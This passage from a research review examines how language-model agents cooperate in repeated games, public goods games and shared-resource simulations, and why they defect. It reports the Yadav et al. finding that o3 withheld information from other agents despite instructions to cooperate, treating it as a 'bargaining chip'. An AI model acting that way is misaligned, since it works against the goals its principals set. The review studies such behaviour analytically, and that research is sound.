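A model that defects on a partner with a good record may have misjudged the partner, or judged correctly but not acted on that judgment. It may also have expected later partners to ignore its own good behaviour, in which case cooperating would only lose it points.

Some evidence suggests that models judge partners poorly. Models that use image scoring by default would treat Ann as badly as Ben, and one punishment would lead to another. In CoopEval, models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, which fits this pattern. However, the published rates don't separate partners' selfish defections from justified ones, so they can't show whether the models were ever more lenient after a justified defection.

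Models seem better at acting on a verdict about a partner when someone supplies it. In Chen's point-sharing games, models could keep any points they did not give away. They sometimes read in the log that a group member had won a tournament, and sometimes that the winner had cheated. Seven of eight models gave the cheating winner between 4.8 and 6.4 points fewer, out of 10, than an honest one, although the cheating had not been aimed at them.

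The models also responded to what others thought of the cheat. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3 became much less willing to give up a point to disavow the cheat publicly. Only 8 per cent of the o3 agents still did so. This means that a lenient group could protect a cheat.

In CoopEval, the models' main weakness was in rewarding good records; they punished recent defectors readily enough. Lack of trust in other players may be part of the reason. GPT-5.2 classified the models' written reasoning and found uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of the decisions with changing partners. It found no appeals to reciprocity in those decisions, though some models cited reciprocity when they had a fixed partner.

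The models' doubts may have been justified. A cooperative move leaves a player better off only if later partners respond to it strongly enough. A model cannot know in the first round whether they will, and Gemini's partners in the public goods game did not. A model could therefore understand reputation and still defect because it expected the other players to ignore reputation.

Two changes to CoopEval would help to separate these explanations. The first is to replace each partner's record with a reliable statement of whether that partner is in good or bad standing, so that the model doesn't have to judge this itself. The second is to make every partner a scripted player that helps anyone in good standing, and to tell the model so, which would remove the need for trust. If the first change restored cooperation, judging was the main obstacle, and if only the second did, the obstacle was trust.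 A model that still defected with both changes would be failing to act on reputation even when doing so was in its own interest.

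## Cooperation in groups, and the difference between ability and motive

In a two-player game, a player who stops cooperating harms only the partner who defected. In a group this is often impossible, because one member's contribution benefits everyone. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game that shows the problem clearly. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or put them all into a pool. The pool doubles, and the players share it equally, so each contribution gives 50 points to every player, including the one who made it. These are the points each player ends up with:

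| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Only D keeps the points | 150 | 150 | 150 | 250 |
| A and D keep the points | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Nobody contributes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose D free-rides and A withholds its next contribution in return. D loses 50 points, but so do B and C, who did nothing wrong. A gains 50, so B and C can't tell whether A is punishing D or has started free-riding too. If they withhold too, everyone drops to 100 points.

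A also can't deter D alone. Suppose that *k* of the other three players permanently stop contributing once D free-rides, while the rest keep contributing. D gets 250 points in the first round and 250 − 50*k* in each later one, compared with 200 a round for contributing. Free-riding no longer earns D more than contributing when the continuation probability δ is at least 1/*k*. That threshold is 1 with one retaliator, which means the game must be certain never to end, 1/2 with two, and 1/3 with all three. A reciprocator in a group therefore has to predict whether the others will retaliate too.

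In a larger group, each member also has more records to keep, three in a group of four and 63 in a group of 64. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that tit-for-tat and reputation are harder to apply in games with many players. In their experiments, players see only how many others cooperated in the last round, so they can respond to the group as a whole but not to any one member.

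### Sharing a lake

In some group games, players take from a common stock instead of adding to one. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of this kind for language models. In its fishing version, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the fish stock collapses if less than 5 tons remain. The agents can safely take 10 tons each every month. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

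Most of the models available in 2024 emptied the resource almost at once. Agents running on Llama-3-70B or Claude 3 Haiku took an average of 20 tons each in the first month and then had nothing left to take, though they could have taken 120 tons each over a year. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs.

Many of these models seem to have been unable to work out a safe catch. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate test questions, and the models' scores on choosing a sustainable catch alone accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long their groups lasted. No model chose sustainably more than 30 per cent of the time. Groups of the better models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk, so discussion partly made up for this weakness.

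The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. The sentence was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", and groups given it survived four months longer on average. But it included the exact sustainable limit, so the models didn't have to calculate it. Having that number may explain more of the improvement than the moral idea does.

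Later models do better. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, simulated a similar fishery with eight models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive. The fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of ordinary runs, although an agent starved in some of these. When the agents could also propose laws and vote on them, the fishery lasted in 85 per cent of runs.

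*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports even higher rates among equals. Groups of four agents running on GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Llama-3.3-70B preserved a shared pool of money in all five runs. This game was easier, however, because agents had little to gain from greed. An agent that took $3 from the pool earned $1 but lost 75 cents from its share of what remained, a net gain of only 25 cents. GPT-4o had a perfect score in this game but scored 53.3 per cent in GovSim.

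Borah also let one agent, the "king", choose last and take any amount of the remaining money. Under a king, GPT-5's groups collapsed in every run, after an average of 3.8 rounds, while GPT-4o's groups survived every run. Emptying the pool is a poor choice even for a selfish king. If the other three take $15 each from a full pool of $120, a king who takes the remaining $75 earns $25. A king who takes $15 earns $20, and the pool refills for the next round.

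### Generations of agents and unfamiliar groups

Groups can also change as their members copy whatever works. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), using the donation game described in the previous section. Agents could see how their partner had recently treated others. The agents that earned most survived into the next generation, and newcomers drew on their strategies. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached the highest average scores, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also spend resources to punish one another, only Claude's societies earned more than they had without punishment.

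In the donation game, refusing to give harms only one recipient, so a society can punish a miser without harming anyone else. Willis and colleagues applied similar selection to games where punishing one player also harms others. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, some meant to benefit the group and some only the player using them, and to turn them into short programs. In a simulation where users copied whichever model and attitude earned more, selfish strategies took over in the larger groups and everyone ended up poorer.

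The difficulty of tracking many players is only part of the reason. In the study's public goods game, the pool doubled regardless of group size. A contributor got back half of each point in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Larger groups therefore gave players a stronger motive to free-ride, and they also made free-riders harder to identify.

The 2024 Concordia contest tested whether agents entered by 25 teams could cooperate with unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar situations (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*). The agents had to haggle over fruit, agree on a pub, decide whether to strike for higher wages, negotiate an alliance between villages, and play social dilemmas on a reality show. Sometimes copies of an entry made up most of the group, and sometimes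 a single copy joined characters written by the organisers.

Entries averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for skills such as persuasion or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Every team had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and could write only the scaffold, so the differences between entries show what a scaffold can add. For the same reason, the low average doesn't show what current models can do. Several participants reported that their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests part of their skill did not carry over to new situations.

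### When reasoning lowers contributions

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning often made language models cooperate less. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single round of a public goods game 100 times, and it contributed 96 times. When it first had to write out five or six steps of reasoning, the rate fell by about 60 per cent. With 15 steps, it contributed 33 per cent of the time.

They then compared models from four companies with and without built-in reasoning. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round:

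| Models (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but by very different amounts. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

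The researchers also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds in groups of four, with some groups mixing the two models. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These totals appear to be the whole group's gain over what it would have had if every member kept all their points, which could be at most 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, while o1 contributed more.

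*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven agents at a time over 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own pool. The software multiplied the contributions to each pool by 1.6 and divided the total equally among that group's members. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take away three, so they could punish a free-rider without harming anyone else. But the researchers shuffled the agents' labels every round, so no agent could follow another from one round to the next.

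People in the original version of this experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. These are the models' results, with "free-riding" meaning a contribution of five tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding (%) | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without built-in reasoning** | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
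| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| **Reasoning models** | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model. But when o3-mini reasoned at greater length, it contributed more, which is hard to explain if reasoning itself discourages cooperation. It also earned less than it did with shorter reasoning, partly because its agents punished one another more. o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini each played only one game, so their figures are less reliable than the others, which are averages over five games.

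The models may contribute little because they are competently pursuing a selfish goal, because they consider only one round at a time, or because training has changed how they are inclined to treat others.

### Pursuing a selfish goal

In a single round of Li and Shirado's game, a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back, whatever the others do. A model whose goal is to earn points should therefore keep them, and many experimenters give models that goal. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of models that break public promises out of self-interest, gave its players the goal "maximize your final payout". A model that breaks a promise under that instruction may just be following it. The models that defected in CoopEval's single-round games may also have been following instructions, since Tewolde and colleagues gave them a selfish goal too.

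However, neither Li and Shirado nor Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told their models what to aim for, so the models supplied the goal themselves. In one trial, the list of reasoning steps that GPT-4o followed ended with ensuring its self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned. In the seven-player game, o1-mini justified contributing nothing by noting that this maximised its own payoff, while Llama-3.3-70B wrote about maximising the project's earnings and influencing the other players.

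A model could reasonably assume that the aim of a game with points is to collect them. A selfish goal can therefore also explain these results, but only if models assume different goals, and that difference itself needs explaining.

### Considering one round at a time

Short-sightedness can't explain defection in a single-round game, because there are no later rounds to overlook. In repeated games, it would lead a selfish player to defect even when cooperation would earn it more. When o1-mini contributed nothing, its reasoning was that the others had been giving about 10 tokens and were unlikely to give more. The reasoning left out the possibility that they might give less in response to its free-riding.

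*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) shared a reserve of electricity that refilled over time. Each agent's goal was to keep its own power on, and the agents could not talk or see one another's withdrawals. All three models preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, they drew the reserve down until it refilled more slowly, and they later ran short of electricity.

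The researchers calculated that selfish agents in the same position would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. The models behaved more like agents that care much less about later rounds. But the calculation assumes that agents know exactly how the reserve refills and wears out. The models may have cared about later rounds and misjudged how quickly the energy would run out.

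Training can reduce short-sightedness, or at least its effects, as the forward-looking examples in *The Memory Curse* seem to have done for Mistral-7B.

Reasoning can also help a group plan ahead. In the harshest version of Rehm's fishery, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Groups got through 12 rounds with nobody starving in 1 of 40 runs without extended reasoning and in 11 of 40 with it. All 11 successful groups did so by removing members, which was not generous but required comparing future catches with future needs. The models were the same in both conditions, so reasoning does not always make a model short-sighted.

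### Dispositions from training

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested motive separately from ability, using ten agents whose tasks required pieces of information held by other agents. An agent could ask for a piece or send one without penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The prompt told all the agents to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue. A selfish agent therefore had no reason to refuse a request, and an agent that followed the instruction would always have agreed.

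The researchers then automated half of the exchange. In one version, the software sent out all the requests, so the agents only had to help when asked. In the other, the software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished work. The scores are percentages of what a perfectly cooperative program achieved, rounded to whole numbers:

| Model | Normal version | Requests automated (tests helping) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
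|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

OpenAI's o3 could do its own work but did not help others do theirs. In 39.3 per cent of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of the reward for a completed task, nearly tripled the output of o3's groups.

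The evidence of unwillingness is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 94.6 per cent of requests in the normal version, so its score should not have fallen by two-thirds when software made the requests instead. Perhaps the agents handled the automated requests differently because there were so many.

Withholding information gained o3 nothing in any round, so neither a selfish goal nor short-sightedness explains it. The model seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation, probably because of its training. Li and Shirado suggest that training with human feedback may make models generous, while reasoning methods may carry over a competitive tendency from programs built to win at poker, but they did not test this. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, yet it helped almost perfectly, so training a model to reason does not necessarily make it uncooperative.

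These dispositions are also easy to shift. Rehm asked models to vote on a law that would remove them from the fishery, and changing one sentence of the prompt raised their approval from 2.5 to 91 per cent. The best explanation may therefore differ between models, and even between prompts.

### What a cooperation rate leaves open

o1 cooperated 20 per cent of the time in a single-round game. Nobody had helped it before that game, so it had nothing to return. It contributed more when it played repeatedly with GPT-4o, which usually contributed, so the low rate does not show that it is incapable of reciprocity. The low scores of o3 in Yadav and colleagues' experiment are also weak evidence about its abilities, because a small bonus improved them so much. GPT-5 failed every time with a king in charge and never among equals.

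High cooperation rates can also mislead, because a model can cooperate without reciprocating. GPT-4o's 96 per cent in a single round was not reciprocity, since the model knew nothing about the other players. In the seven-player game, o3-mini at low and medium effort kept giving about half its tokens whatever happened. A model that gave more but was equally unresponsive would look like an excellent cooperator. The five agents in GovSim could preserve the lake indefinitely by each taking 10 tons a month, without remembering anything about one another.

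The most useful test here, of those set out earlier for a capacity, is whether behaviour changes with the partner. Piatti and colleagues came close to running this test when they added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents after three months. The newcomer also ran on GPT-4o but was told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. Groups survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 of 15 without a newcomer, a difference that could easily be chance. In one of the surviving groups, the newcomer began with a very large catch, the others objected, and it took less in later months. Their objections are better evidence of reciprocity than the survival rate, because they depended on what the newcomer had done.
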